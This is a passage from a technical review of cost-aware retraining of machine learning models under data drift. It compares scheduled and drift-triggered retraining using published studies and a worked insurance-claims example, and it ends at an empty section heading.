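An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but a real change can be too small or too brief to justify the cost of retraining the insurer's model. Dasari observes that researchers on drift detection have mostly studied whether drift occurred and have paid less attention to when a response is worth its cost. Žliobaitė and colleagues addressed cost in 2015. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes them as treating an update as an investment that has to earn a return.

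*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) reduces the decision to one inequality. Retraining costs money whether or not the change is real, while keeping the old model does damage only if it is. Retraining therefore pays when

P(shift) > (cost of retraining) / (cost of keeping a stale model)

Suppose retraining costs the insurer $5,000, and a stale classifier would cause $18,000 of extra errors over the next six months. Retraining then breaks even when the probability that the classifier is stale is 28%. In the earlier example of a daily drift test, only 15% of alarms were real, so an alarm alone would not justify retraining. At the lower false-alarm rate, 65% were real, so an alarm would be enough. Evidence from outside the data can also raise the probability. The paper suggests assuming a shift is more likely around product launches, price changes and policy changes, and the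 insurer could do this around the date windscreen cover ends, which it knows.

The inequality leaves out the option of waiting. Damage of $18,000 over six months is about $100 a day, so waiting five more days to collect evidence costs at most $500 in extra errors. Five days is long enough to audit 250 claims, and $500 is small compared with the cost of a needless retraining.

### The cost ratio and the break-even point

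Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put retraining and errors on one scale. If a retraining costs c, an error costs e and the model makes N predictions in a period, the cost ratio is

α = c / (eN)

The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. For the insurer, with $5,000 per retraining, $10 per error and 200 claims a day, α = 5,000 / (10 × 200) = 2.5 when the period is one day. A longer period lowers α, to 0.083 for 30 days.

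The total cost of a retraining schedule over T periods is

C = eN × (α × R + Σ pe(r(t), t))

where R is the number of retrainings, r(t) is the period in which the team trained the model that is in use at time t, and pe(i, t) is the expected error rate of model i on the data of period t. The best schedule is the one with the lowest C.

If the error rate has risen by 5 percentage points, the classifier makes 10 extra errors a day, which cost $100. A $5,000 retraining that restores the old error rate therefore pays for itself in 50 days. In general, the payback time in days is α/Δ, where Δ is the reduction in the error rate, so here it is 2.5/0.05 = 50. After windscreen cover ends, the error rate is 9 points too high and the payback time is 28 days.

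Δ is the difference in error rate between the old and new models on the same current claims, which can be much smaller than the rise in error rate since release. In the storm example, the whole rise comes from a larger share of water damage claims. If a retrained classifier errs on these claims as often as the old one, retraining gains nothing. Even if retraining returned the error rate to its level at release, it would save only $3,000 over a 30-day storm season.

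A team can estimate Δ by maintaining a second model. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) does this for Bayesian models. It compares the deployed model with a "shadow" version that keeps updating on new data, and uses the difference to decide when to refresh the deployed model. The insurer could train a candidate and compare it with the current classifier on a week's claims that the candidate has not seen, which would be enough to show a 5-point gain clearly. This only helps if most of the $5,000 goes on checking and releasing a model, because the insurer must pay for training before it can decide.

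### The best interval when error grows steadily

Suppose that the error rate grows by b per day after each retraining and that retraining always returns it to the same starting level. If the insurer retrains every τ days, the error rate is on average bτ/2 above that level. In units of eN, the daily cost is

α/τ + bτ/2

Retraining more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative, −α/τ² + b/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

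τ* = √(2α/b)

If α = 2.5 and the error rate grows by 0.1 percentage points a day (b = 0.001), the interval is √5,000 ≈ 71 days. The error rate is about 7 points above its starting level just before each retraining.

| Interval | Retraining per day | Extra errors per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $357 | $14 | $371 |
| 30 days | $167 | $30 | $197 |
| 71 days | $70 | $71 | $141 |
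| 140 days | $36 | $140 | $176 |

The square root makes the interval less sensitive to changes in its inputs. If drift becomes four times as fast, the insurer should retrain only twice as often.

At the best interval, the extra errors since the last retraining have cost as much as a retraining, because bτ*²/2 = α. The insurer can therefore follow the schedule without knowing b, by counting extra errors and retraining when they reach 500, which is $5,000 at $10 each. The rule works less well for an abrupt change. After a permanent 5-point jump, the count takes 50 days to reach 500, and the insurer pays $5,000 for errors and another $5,000 for the retraining. Retraining at once would have cost $5,000 in total.

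### CARA

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA), which learns a retraining rule from past data. It distinguishes labelled data from queries, the cases for which users want predictions. In the paper's example, an estate agency's customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the agency's model has drifted, but retraining would hardly improve the answers customers receive.

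CARA works as follows:

1. For each query, it averages the current model's errors on the latest batch of labelled cases, giving more weight to cases that resemble the query.
2. It calculates the same average for the batch on which it trained the model, and subtracts it. The sum of these differences over all queries is the staleness cost, an estimate of the errors caused by keeping the old model.
3. The user states the retraining cost κ as a number of errors. For the insurer, κ is 500.
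4. CARA searches past data for the rule that would have minimised the sum of staleness and retraining costs, and applies that rule from then on.

The rule takes one of three forms. The last column assumes weekly batches and a lasting 5-point rise, which adds 70 errors a week. It excludes label delay.

| Form | When it retrains | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The current batch's staleness cost reaches a limit | With a limit of 60 errors, after the first week |
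| Cumulative | The staleness cost since the last retraining reaches a limit | With a limit of 500 errors, after the eighth week |
| Periodic | A fixed number of batches has passed | With a period of 10 weeks, at the next ten-week mark |

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared these rules with an oracle, an algorithm that knows all future data and picks the cheapest schedule in hindsight. The following figures are averages over a range of retraining costs and show how far each rule's total cost was above or away from the oracle's on three real datasets:

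| Rule | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, cumulative | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| CARA, periodic | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Retrain when one batch's staleness cost reaches κ | 11% | 9% | 26% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| DDM | 157% | 100% | 57% |

On the electricity data, retraining after every ADWIN or DDM alarm cost far more than never retraining. ADWIN retrained 20 times and DDM about 12 times, while threshold CARA retrained 2.4 times. But the rule that only compares one batch's staleness with κ did almost as well as threshold CARA on all three datasets, so CARA's search through past data added little.

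Two details weaken the case for CARA. The costs in this comparison come from CARA's own staleness estimates, which favours rules tuned on those estimates. Also, none of CARA's three forms had a higher average accuracy than either drift detector on any of these datasets, although the abstract claims better accuracy than the detectors on real data. On forest cover, threshold CARA was right 66% of the time, compared with 80% for ADWIN and 76% for DDM.

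Regol and colleagues dispute CARA's assumptions that the task stays equally difficult and that the distribution of the data hardly changes. CARA needs both assumptions because it uses the old model's errors on the old data to estimate how well a new model would perform before anyone has trained it. Suppose garages begin to write vaguer reports, so that the old classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 15% and no classifier can do better. CARA would measure 5 points of staleness, but retraining would not lower the error rate.

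The objection applies to CARA's estimate, not to the idea of counting only avoidable errors. If CARA had the true error rate of a freshly trained model in every period, it would subtract the same total from the cost of every schedule, so the schedule with the lowest cost would stay the same.

### Forecasting the cost of each choice

Regol and colleagues' own method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), predicts the error rates of current and future models directly. At each period it takes these steps:

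1. It collects the error rates of earlier models on later data. In the main experiments, seven earlier periods supplied 21 such results.
2. It fits a linear regression that predicts an error rate from the period of training, the period of use, the time between them and a measure of how far the average inputs have recently moved.
3. It turns each prediction into a probability distribution between 0 and 1, with the predicted error rate as its mean.
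4. It adds up the distributions for the remaining periods under "retrain" and under "keep", including α for each retraining. Both totals assume that later decisions will follow the same procedure.
5. It compares the 95% quantiles of the two totals, the costs that each choice should exceed only 5% of the time, and retrains if the quantile for "retrain" is lower.
6. It adds the latest results to its data and refits the regression for the next decision.

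Suppose the insurer plans to replace the whole system in three months. UPF predicts monthly error rates of 15%, 16% and 17% for the current classifier, and 10%, 11% and 12% for a new one. The expected cost is 0.48 for "keep" and 0.33 + 0.083 = 0.413 for "retrain", a difference of 0.067. A month of nothing but errors would cost $60,000, so retraining would save an expected 0.067 × $60,000, or about $4,000.

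Using a quantile to guard against uncertain forecasts makes little difference in UPF, because UPF gives every forecast the same variance and treats the forecasts as independent. Both totals cover the same number of periods, so they have the same variance, and the 95% quantile adds nearly the same margin to each. In Regol and colleagues' comparison, replacing the median with the 95% quantile reduced the cost by at most about 4%, and slightly increased it on the electricity data.

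The electricity task is to predict whether the price in New South Wales will rise or fall. Each trial covers eight periods, and the costs below are in units of eN:

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Cost at α = 0.1 | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Cost at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| ADWIN, 50% level | 1.17 | 2.39 | 1.17 | 3.32 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.33 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
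| CARA, cumulative | 0.33 | 2.68 | 0 | 2.78 |
| CARA, periodic | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Oracle | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

When the cost of retraining was low, UPF had the lowest total cost of the practical methods, but it retrained less than half as often as the oracle and its total cost was 16% higher. ADWIN ignores α, so it retrained equally often in both settings. This did little harm at α = 0.1 but added a lot to its total cost at α = 0.9.

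The results at α = 0.9 don't show whether UPF is better than CARA. Neither threshold CARA nor the oracle retrained, yet their costs are 2.78 and 2.68. The same schedule on the same data must give the same cost, so the two rows cannot come from the same runs. UPF's advantage over CARA is only 0.09, smaller than this unexplained gap of 0.10. Regol and colleagues also ran CARA on the absolute staleness cost, omitting the subtraction in CARA's second step, so their baseline differs from the published algorithm.

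Over the whole range of α, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and threshold CARA had the lowest on the seventh, flight delays. On three of the six, UPF's cost was less than 0.5% below that of the next-best method. Its largest gain was on wildlife photographs, where its cost was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for the next-best method and 2.50 for the oracle, but that experiment had only three trials.

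#### A limit on the number of retrainings

Regol and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how many retrainings the best schedule can contain. Let L be the largest difference in error rate, on any period's data, between two models trained one period apart. The published bound is

R ≤ T − √(α/L)

This can't be right as printed. Take a single period (T = 1) in which retraining lowers the error rate by 0.5 and costs α = 0.4. Retraining clearly pays, but the bound is 1 − √0.8 ≈ 0.11, which rules it out. The proof shows that going from r retrainings to r + 1 can save at most L(T − r)². The last retraining in the best schedule takes the number from R − 1 to R and must save at least α, so the proof supports

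R ≤ T + 1 − √(α/L)

Even the corrected bound is loose. With steady growth of 3 points a month, L is 0.03, and the insurer's bound over 12 months is R ≤ 13 − √(0.083/0.03) ≈ 11.3. This excludes only retraining in all 12 months, while the square-root formula gives about five retrainings a year. The bound is more useful for showing that retraining can never be worthwhile, which requires α to exceed L × T².

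### Updating within a fixed budget

Some teams have a limit on computing or energy and no price for an error. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, minimise the average loss subject to a cap on the average update cost. Their method keeps a running debt Q. If an update costs λ and the budget allows λ̄ per period, then

Q_new = max(0, Q + λ × (1 if the model updates, otherwise 0) − λ̄)

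The model updates when the estimated gain Ĝ, multiplied by a weight V, exceeds a threshold that rises with the debt:

V × Ĝ > λQ + ½(λ² − 2λ̄λ)

Suppose the insurer checks weekly and its budget allows one update every ten weeks on average, so λ = 1 and λ̄ = 0.1. With no debt, the threshold is 0.4. An update raises the debt to 0.9 and the threshold to 1.3. The debt then falls by 0.1 a week and reaches zero after nine weeks. Until then, a second update requires a larger estimated gain than it would with no debt.

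The exact gain depends on future data, so the experiments use a substitute. It combines how far the current loss is above the lowest loss so far with how much the loss has just risen. Piaseczny and colleagues simulated drift by replacing a dataset's images with images from other domains, and allowed updates in 10% of 250 periods. On PACS, a set of pictures in several styles, the average accuracies were:

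| Course of the drift | RCCDA | Update every 10 periods | Best of the four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden bursts | 72.8% | 65.1% | 67.4% |
| Spikes at random times | 73.0% | 55.3% | 60.8% |
| Repeated slow waves | 67.0% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| One slow shift and return | 72.0% | 65.5% | 71.7% |

RCCDA had the highest accuracy in all four cases, although its lead in the last was far smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead was largest for the random spikes, where saving the budget for the right moment matters most.

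RCCDA is guaranteed to stay within budget only in the long run, so it can exceed the budget over short periods. The proof also assumes an error-free estimate of the gain, which no real system has. The budget guarantee doesn't need that assumption if the estimated gain has a maximum and every update uses the same amount of resources, because a large enough debt then blocks every further update, however inaccurate the estimate. A poor estimate instead makes RCCDA waste updates at the wrong times.

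RCCDA needs the current loss at every step, but the insurer's losses are a week old. In the experiments, each update was a few training steps on the existing model, which takes much less work than building, checking and releasing a new one. An update that fits the budget may still not be worth its cost, since an insurer that can afford five retrainings a year may need only two.

### A policy learned by trial and error

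*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* presents DARE, a system that uses the results of its past decisions to learn when to update a model. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses an action based on current measurements and then observes the reward for that action only. For each batch of 200 flights, DARE either updates a model that predicts delays or leaves it unchanged. The bandit, LinUCB, picks the action with the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty, so it sometimes tries an action it has little data on.

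DARE's reward is the change in the model's performance minus the computing time and a fixed penalty for each update. DARE also receives a bonus for leaving the model alone when measured drift is low, so its tendency to hold off on updates is partly built into the reward.

On 120,000 flights, DARE updated the model in 1.6% of batches and reached an average F1 of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for updating every tenth batch and 0.15 for a drift threshold with a persistence rule. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged flights that are late) and recall (the share of late flights that the model flags). DARE also used 88% less computing time than updating every tenth batch (0.3 seconds instead of 2.3 seconds over the entire run).

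These results do not show that the model could predict delays. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of late and punctual flights that it classified correctly, was 0.506, where guessing gives 0.5. Updating every tenth batch gave 0.509. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so flagging every flight would give a precision of 0.175, a recall of 1 and

F1 = 2 × 0.175 × 1 / (0.175 + 1) ≈ 0.30

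This is well above DARE's 0.21, and averaging F1 over batches would lower it only slightly. DARE's average precision was 0.16, below the share of late flights.

The paper acknowledges that balanced accuracy is close to chance for every policy, but argues that precision and recall still distinguish the policies. But a model at chance level can raise its F1 just by flagging more flights. Consistent with this, DARE's model found 60% of late flights, while the model updated every tenth batch found 48%. In another test, delaying the labels by ten batches raised DARE's F1 from 0.206 to 0.223. Older information should not help, so differences of this size may be noise.

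The results include no usable comparison with a model that was never updated. The row for that model contains only zeros, including for balanced accuracy, which would mean that it misclassified every flight. Even a model that never flags anything has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that updating was better than doing nothing.

DARE made 169 updates when the researchers rewarded it for accuracy, compared with 8 when they rewarded it for F1. This finding doesn't depend on the quality of the flight model. Because the choice of metric can change a learned policy so much, a team has to decide how serious each kind of error is before it lets an algorithm choose when to retrain.

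### When the cost ratio is uncertain

Few teams know exactly what an error costs, which is an obvious objection to every rule based on α. Regol and colleagues tested how much a wrong α matters by giving UPF and CARA one value and calculating the total cost with another. Only large mistakes in α raised the total cost by more than 1%, and overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it.

This is less reassuring than it seems. The test used one dataset, where the task is to predict which game reviews a website will select as top critiques. On that dataset, UPF's cost was only 0.6% above the oracle's over the full range of α, and threshold CARA's was 1% above. If several schedules cost almost the same, a wrong α can't raise the cost much. A test on the electricity or wildlife data, where the methods differ far more, would be more informative.

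The square-root formula, which holds only for steady drift, gives a better reason not to worry about moderate mistakes in α. If α is wrong by a factor of two, the interval is wrong by a factor of 1.4, and the total of retraining costs and extra errors rises by 6%. If it is wrong by a factor of four, the total rises by 25%.

After an abrupt change, the insurer can calculate how much an error must cost for retraining to be worthwhile. Suppose it expects to use a new classifier for 180 days and to avoid 10 errors a day, or 1,800 in total. If retraining costs $5,000, it is worthwhile when an error costs more than 5,000 / 1,800 ≈ $2.78. A manager who doesn't know whether an error costs $6 or $15 can still decide to retrain, because both are above $2.78.

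The larger risk is leaving out categories of cost. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* lists validation, governance and disruption to users as well as computing. Regol and colleagues add collecting and cleaning data and the risk of releasing a new model. If the insurer's $5,000 covers only training and release, and adjusters spend another $4,000 of their time checking the new classifier, the payback time for a 5-point gain rises from 50 to 90 days. Disruption is harder to estimate in dollars. Adjusters may have learned which of the old classifier's answers to distrust, and they would have to learn this again for the new one.

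A single price per error also leaves out differences in cost between kinds of error. Wrongly rejecting a valid claim may lead to a complaint or a lawsuit, while wrongly accepting a small invalid one costs only the payout. Two classifiers with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in cost, so the insurer should price each kind of error separately and add up the costs.

Dasari notes that theoretical work on cost-aware retraining typically ignores the delay before a new model goes live. If the insurer needs 10 days to train, check and release a classifier, the old one's extra errors cost another $1,000 in the meantime, and the break-even point moves from 50 to 60 days after the decision. If the disturbance lasts 55 days, the delay turns a small gain from retraining into a loss.

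## Scheduled and event-driven responses compared

An insurer that retrains its classifier on the first Monday of every month needs no detector, threshold or estimate of the probability of drift. A chance run of errors can't trigger retraining, and the people who check each new model can plan their work months ahead. *When to retrain machine learning models*, a lesson in the monitoring company Evidently AI's online course, calls a schedule good enough to start with, though rarely optimal. Frequent retraining can also increase sales. Böther and colleagues cite the food-delivery platform GrubHub, whose purchase rate rose by 20% when it retrained its model daily instead of weekly.

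Scheduled retraining takes as much work when conditions are stable as when they are changing. Each retraining also risks replacing a good model with a worse one if the team lacks a solid evaluation procedure. A change that occurs between retraining dates isn't addressed until the next one. With monthly retraining, the average wait is 15 days, plus the time needed to train and release the new model.

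A trigger avoids retraining in quiet periods and can start it between scheduled dates. Evidently AI considers this approach a good fit where updates are costly and approvals are complex. But the team needs reliable monitoring and must accept false or late alarms.

### Checking dates and acting dates

Most event-driven systems, like the insurer's evening rule, still check at fixed intervals. Modyn, the training platform that Böther and colleagues built, recalculates its drift score after every 100, 250 or 500 new cases, depending on the setting. Checking costs far less than acting on the result. For the insurer, 365 evening checks a year cost almost nothing, while 365 retrainings at $5,000 each would cost about $1.8 million.

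The two approaches differ in how many checking dates lead to a retraining, and a fair test should give both about the same number of retrainings. Several recent studies instead compare a trigger with a schedule that retrains at every opportunity. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) divided 23,190 samples of Android malware into batches of 50 in date order. Retraining only after a detector signalled drift was almost as accurate as retraining on every batch, with far fewer models. They did not test retraining on every fifth or tenth batch, which might have done equally well. They also tuned the classifiers on the test cases and describe their results as an upper bound.

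*Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) compares a drift trigger with daily retraining on four kinds of data. On synthetic data, the trigger led to 30 retrainings, 15% as many as the daily schedule, and the average losses differed by less than 0.003. On heartbeat recordings, where the relation between inputs and labels drifts, the trigger did substantially worse than daily retraining.

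*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou et al., 2025) measured the energy used by models that predict disk and job failures in data centres. Retraining only when drift was detected used up to 40% less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule, provided the detector was reliable. An oversensitive detector can cancel this saving because it uses energy itself and triggers needless retraining.

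### Modyn's triggers

Böther and colleagues did include sparser schedules. Their system, Modyn, replays a dataset in chronological order and supports triggers based on elapsed time, the amount of new data, accuracy and input drift. To detect drift in images or text, it converts each case into an embedding and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between current cases and those at the last trigger. In these experiments, each trigger fine-tunes the previous model on all data since the last trigger, so every policy trains on the same cases in total. Böther and colleagues measure a policy's overhead by its number of trainings, because each new model would have to pass deployment checks.

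The first dataset, Yearbook, contains 33,431 training photographs from school yearbooks between 1930 and 2013. Models trained on the early decades lose accuracy in the 1970s, perhaps because hairstyles changed.

| When Modyn trains | Trainings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1% |
| Every 3 years | 26 | 92.8% |
| Every 5 years | About 15 | 92.4% |
| Drift score in the top 5% of the previous 15 scores | 14 | 92.7% |
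| Drift score above 0.05, 1-day window | 8 | 90.1% |
| The same kind of trigger with a 5-day window | 3 | 88% |

A five-yearly schedule has 15 trainings, a fifth of the 75 in the yearly schedule. The percentile trigger used about as many trainings as the five-yearly schedule and was 0.3 points more accurate. Compared with the yearly schedule, it used 61 fewer trainings and was 0.4 points less accurate, but the three-yearly schedule already used 49 fewer and was 0.3 points less accurate.

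The percentile trigger, which Modyn calls AutoDrift, is partly a schedule. To be in the top 5% of the previous 15 scores, a new score must be about as high as the highest of them. If nothing were changing and the scores were independent, this would happen roughly once in 16 checks. Yearbook allows about 134 checks at one every 250 photographs, so about 8 trainings would start by chance. At one check every 100 photographs, about 21 would. The 14 trainings are therefore weak evidence that the trigger found drift.

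AutoDrift's practical advantage is that nobody has to choose a drift threshold. The fixed thresholds differed by a factor of 100, from 0.05 on Yearbook to 0.0005 on the second dataset. That dataset contains about 2 million titles of scientific papers from 1990 to 2024, which the model must sort into 172 categories. Accuracy on it declines slowly instead of dipping once.

On the titles, accuracy triggers were just as sensitive to their settings. A trigger with a 75% threshold fired 154 times, while one with a 70% threshold fired only 12 times, probably because the model could not reach 75%. AutoDrift, with 30 trainings, averaged 73.8% on a measure that counts a title as correct if either of the model's top two categories is right. If the accuracy trigger used the same measure, a 75% threshold would keep firing however often the model was trained.

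The fixed drift threshold triggered 6 trainings and gave 70% accuracy on the titles. A schedule of one training every five years, which means six or seven trainings in 34 years, was slightly more accurate. A schedule can also count cases instead of years. Because researchers submitted more papers each year, the triggers based on the amount of data fired more and more often.

On the Yearbook dataset, an accuracy threshold of 80% did better than one of 85%, although stricter thresholds usually helped. The 80% trigger fired slightly later and produced a more accurate model. An early alarm can start retraining before there is enough data from the new state.

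### Dasari's simulations

Dasari tested what happens when retrainings are scarce and slow. His 3,933 runs compare three policies with a model that is never retrained:

- The periodic policy divides the length of the stream by the budget and retrains at that interval.
- The error-threshold policy retrains when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeds a limit, which is 27% on synthetic data.
- The third policy retrains when ADWIN detects a change in the error rate.

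The budget is 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream. Retraining latency is the time from the decision to retrain until the new model serves predictions. It is 11, 105 or 520 cases in the main runs and 3 or 2,050 in extra runs. The synthetic streams have 10,000 cases and start to drift at case 5,000. The drift is abrupt, gradual over 1,000 cases, or recurring, switching between two states every 1,000 cases. Dasari also used 50,000-case streams of network traffic (LUFlow) and consumer loans (LendingClub).

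Each experiment used two learning modes, one in which the model makes a small update after every case and one in which it does not change between retrainings.

When the model was updated after every case, the choice of retraining policy made no practical difference, because the model had already adapted by the time any policy triggered retraining. On the synthetic streams, accuracy after the drift began was between 77.1% and 77.4% under all three policies and the control. None of the 54 comparisons across the three datasets met the criterion for practical significance, which requires, among other things, a gap of more than 2 percentage points.

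Incremental updates don't work well in every case. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) compared a method labelled "Incremental" with the paper's own rule for choosing when to retrain. On motion-capture data, the incremental method had an average squared error of 18.2 with one type of model and 413 with a neural network, compared with 8.0 and 7.1 for the paper's rule. Some organisations also rule out incremental updates because nobody can check a model that changes after every case.

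With frozen models, the choice of policy mattered a great deal. The table gives the accuracy after the start of drift on synthetic data, averaged over budgets, latencies and ten random seeds:

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

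The periodic policy beat the two triggers by 8.6 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift, and the gaps remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under recurring drift, the error threshold beat the schedule by 4.1 points, but that gap could be due to chance (corrected p = 0.14). An error trigger tends to fire soon after a switch, while a fixed schedule coincides with one only by chance.

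The schedule also had the highest average on both real datasets. On LUFlow with abrupt drift, it reached 88.4%, compared with 78.0% for the error threshold and 61.8% for ADWIN. Its lead was smaller on LendingClub, where it averaged 70.4%, compared with 66.7% for the error threshold and 69.2% for ADWIN. Each real dataset had only three streams, too few for a firm statistical test.

### How the triggers wasted their budgets

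The error threshold used up its retrainings too early. At a latency of 11 cases, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before an abrupt change and none afterwards. Since 11.7 is the average of the retraining budgets (5, 10 and 20), it had no retrainings left when the change came. Its accuracy after the change was 49.3%, about the same as without any retraining.

This outcome follows from the settings. Dasari set the threshold at 27% because the normal error rate was 23.8%. Over 200 cases, the error rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.238 × 0.762 / 200) ≈ 3.0 percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal. At any given moment, the window had about a 14% probability of exceeding it by chance, and the policy had 5,000 cases in which to fire before anything changed.

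The short latency probably made this worse. When a new model goes live 11 cases after the alarm, nearly all of the 200 cases in the window are still the ones that caused it. Unless the simulator clears the window, which the paper doesn't mention, the policy can fire again immediately and use up 20 retrainings within about 220 cases. A cool-down of 200 cases would prevent this.

The threshold also seems to have been set for the wrong model. Dasari measured the 23.8% on 81 configurations. The count of 81 matches the first phase of the study, which combined three kinds of drift, three budgets, three latencies and three seeds, and used a model that updated after every case. He reports no new calibration for the frozen model. A frozen model learns from one batch and then stops, so its normal error rate is plausibly a few points higher. If it is, a 27% threshold is close to that normal rate or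 even below it.

The results at high latency support this explanation. With a latency of 520 cases, the policy could not fire again until its window had refilled. It retrained 3.7 times before the abrupt change and 4.2 times after it, and its accuracy rose from 49.3% to 71.7%. The schedule's accuracy fell by less than a point between low and high latency, so it must have been about 70%. In this setting, a trigger with an accidental cool-down did at least as well as the schedule.

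ADWIN had the opposite problem and left most of its allowed retrainings unused. With frozen models and gradual drift, it used 30% of them. Part of the cause may be the window size of 500 that Dasari lists. If this caps the detector's memory, the Hoeffding limit with δ = 0.002 requires accuracy in the two halves of a full window to differ by about 23.5 percentage points before ADWIN signals drift. An abrupt fall in accuracy from 76% to 49% only narrowly exceeds this threshold. If the same fall is spread evenly over 1,000 cases, the halves differ by at most about 7 points, except by chance. If ADWIN could use all 5,000 earlier cases, it would signal drift about three quarters of the way through the transition.

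### Latency has to fit the interval

Latency can also reduce the number of retrainings a schedule delivers. If 20 retrainings are planned over 10,000 cases, the interval is 500 cases. With a latency of 520 cases, each retraining is still under way when the next is due, so the system skips every second date and retrains only about 10 times. Dasari's rule is to keep retraining latency below the interval.

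The insurer's release process took 10 days, so it could not keep to a 7-day schedule. If it skipped any date on which a retraining was under way, it would retrain every 14 days, less often than on an 11-day schedule. DataRobot's *Retraining*, the documentation for a commercial machine learning platform, describes the same rule. If an hourly retraining takes longer than an hour, the platform finishes it and ignores the missed start time.

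High latency affects triggers more when their alarms are few and late. At a latency of 520 cases, the schedule used 83% of its budget, the error threshold used 77%, and ADWIN used 23%.

### How far the result carries

Dasari's study is a single-author preprint, but he has published the code and the results of every run. The study uses one linear classifier and assumes that labels arrive immediately. Delayed labels would hurt both scheduled and triggered retraining, because a model retrained soon after a change would have few labelled cases from after the change.

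The design favours the schedule in other ways. The periodic policy is set using the stream's length, so its budget is spread exactly over the stream. The main change comes in the middle, when about half of the scheduled retrainings are still available. On synthetic data, the first useful one comes 500 to 1,000 cases after the change if latency doesn't block it. All streams contain drift, so the study can't show a trigger's main advantage, which would appear on a stream without drift. The study also ranks policies by accuracy alone, so the retrainings ADWIN saved don't count in its favour.

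A better trigger could have beaten the schedule. If it had put a new model into service 500 cases after the abrupt change, and that model had been right 76% of the time, average accuracy over the 5,000 cases after the change would have been (500 × 49% + 4,500 × 76%) / 5,000 ≈ 73%, with one retraining. The schedule reached 70.3% with 5 to 20 retrainings. The study is good evidence that a carelessly set trigger can do much worse than a schedule, but it provides little evidence about a trigger with a calibrated threshold and a cool-down.

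### Why Modyn and Dasari seem to disagree

Böther and colleagues conclude that triggers based on the data can reduce cost, while Dasari recommends a schedule for frozen models. Much of the difference comes from the consequences of a false alarm. Böther and colleagues' system, Modyn, has no training budget, so an unnecessary training never prevents a later one. It also fine-tunes on all the data since the last trigger, so an extra training discards little. In Dasari's simulator, each retraining fits a new model to recent data and uses part of a fixed budget.

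Modyn's experiments also leave out retraining latency. Böther and colleagues tried several thresholds on the same data they used for the comparison, so a team that has to choose a threshold in advance should expect a worse result. The accuracy and drift triggers also had help from a schedule at the start, because Modyn trained at least once every three years during a warm-up of 3,500 Yearbook samples.

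The triggers also use different signals. Modyn's drift triggers compare inputs, which is useful when the appearance of school photographs changes. They would detect nothing in Dasari's synthetic streams because the input distribution never changes.

The measured results conflict less than the conclusions do. On Yearbook, retraining every three years gave higher accuracy than every drift trigger that Böther and colleagues report, and retraining every five years did almost as well as AutoDrift with the same number of trainings.

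### A test with a bank's delays

In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues compared scheduled retraining with retraining triggered by drift detectors, using 1.09 million transactions that BGL BNP Paribas recorded over 5.6 years. They applied delays the bank had measured, with labels arriving after 10 days and a new model needing another 28 days to pass validation. They could not consider updating the model after every transaction because the bank's security rules forbid feeding it live data without manual checks.

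The better policy depended on the number of retrainings. Schedules worked best for up to 7 retrainings, and neither approach was clearly ahead between 7 and 22. Above 22, detectors that monitor the error rate performed as well as schedules while requiring fewer retrainings. One of them, HDDM-W, performed better with 32 retrainings than the best schedule with 136.

That last result probably makes the detector look better than it is. The researchers tuned the detectors on earlier data, but then compared each method's best result on the test period, out of 17 settings for HDDM-W and 7 intervals for the schedule. The extra settings gave HDDM-W more chances of a lucky result. The gain from more frequent retraining was also modest. In a separate test without delays, retraining 20 times as often improved the model by the equivalent of roughly 1,350 transactions, by the researchers' conversion.

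These thresholds help explain Dasari's results. His budgets of 5 to 20 retrainings fall in the range where Simonetto and colleagues found that scheduled retraining did at least as well as event-driven retraining. The numbers may not transfer directly, since a budget of 20 retrainings over 10,000 cases is different from the same budget over several years.

Delay can also make both approaches useless. On the Australian electricity data, with the bank's delays, no schedule or detector did better than never retraining, because the market had changed by the time a new model went live. With shorter delays of 1 day for labels and 9 days for release, error-based detectors gave the best results for 12 or more retrainings, but never retraining was still best with fewer.

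A schedule is also less sensitive to changes in the delay. The researchers tuned every method for a 28-day delay, then halved or doubled it. On the bank's data, only the schedule, HDDM-W and one detector that compares input distributions still had settings among the best in both cases.

### Combining the two

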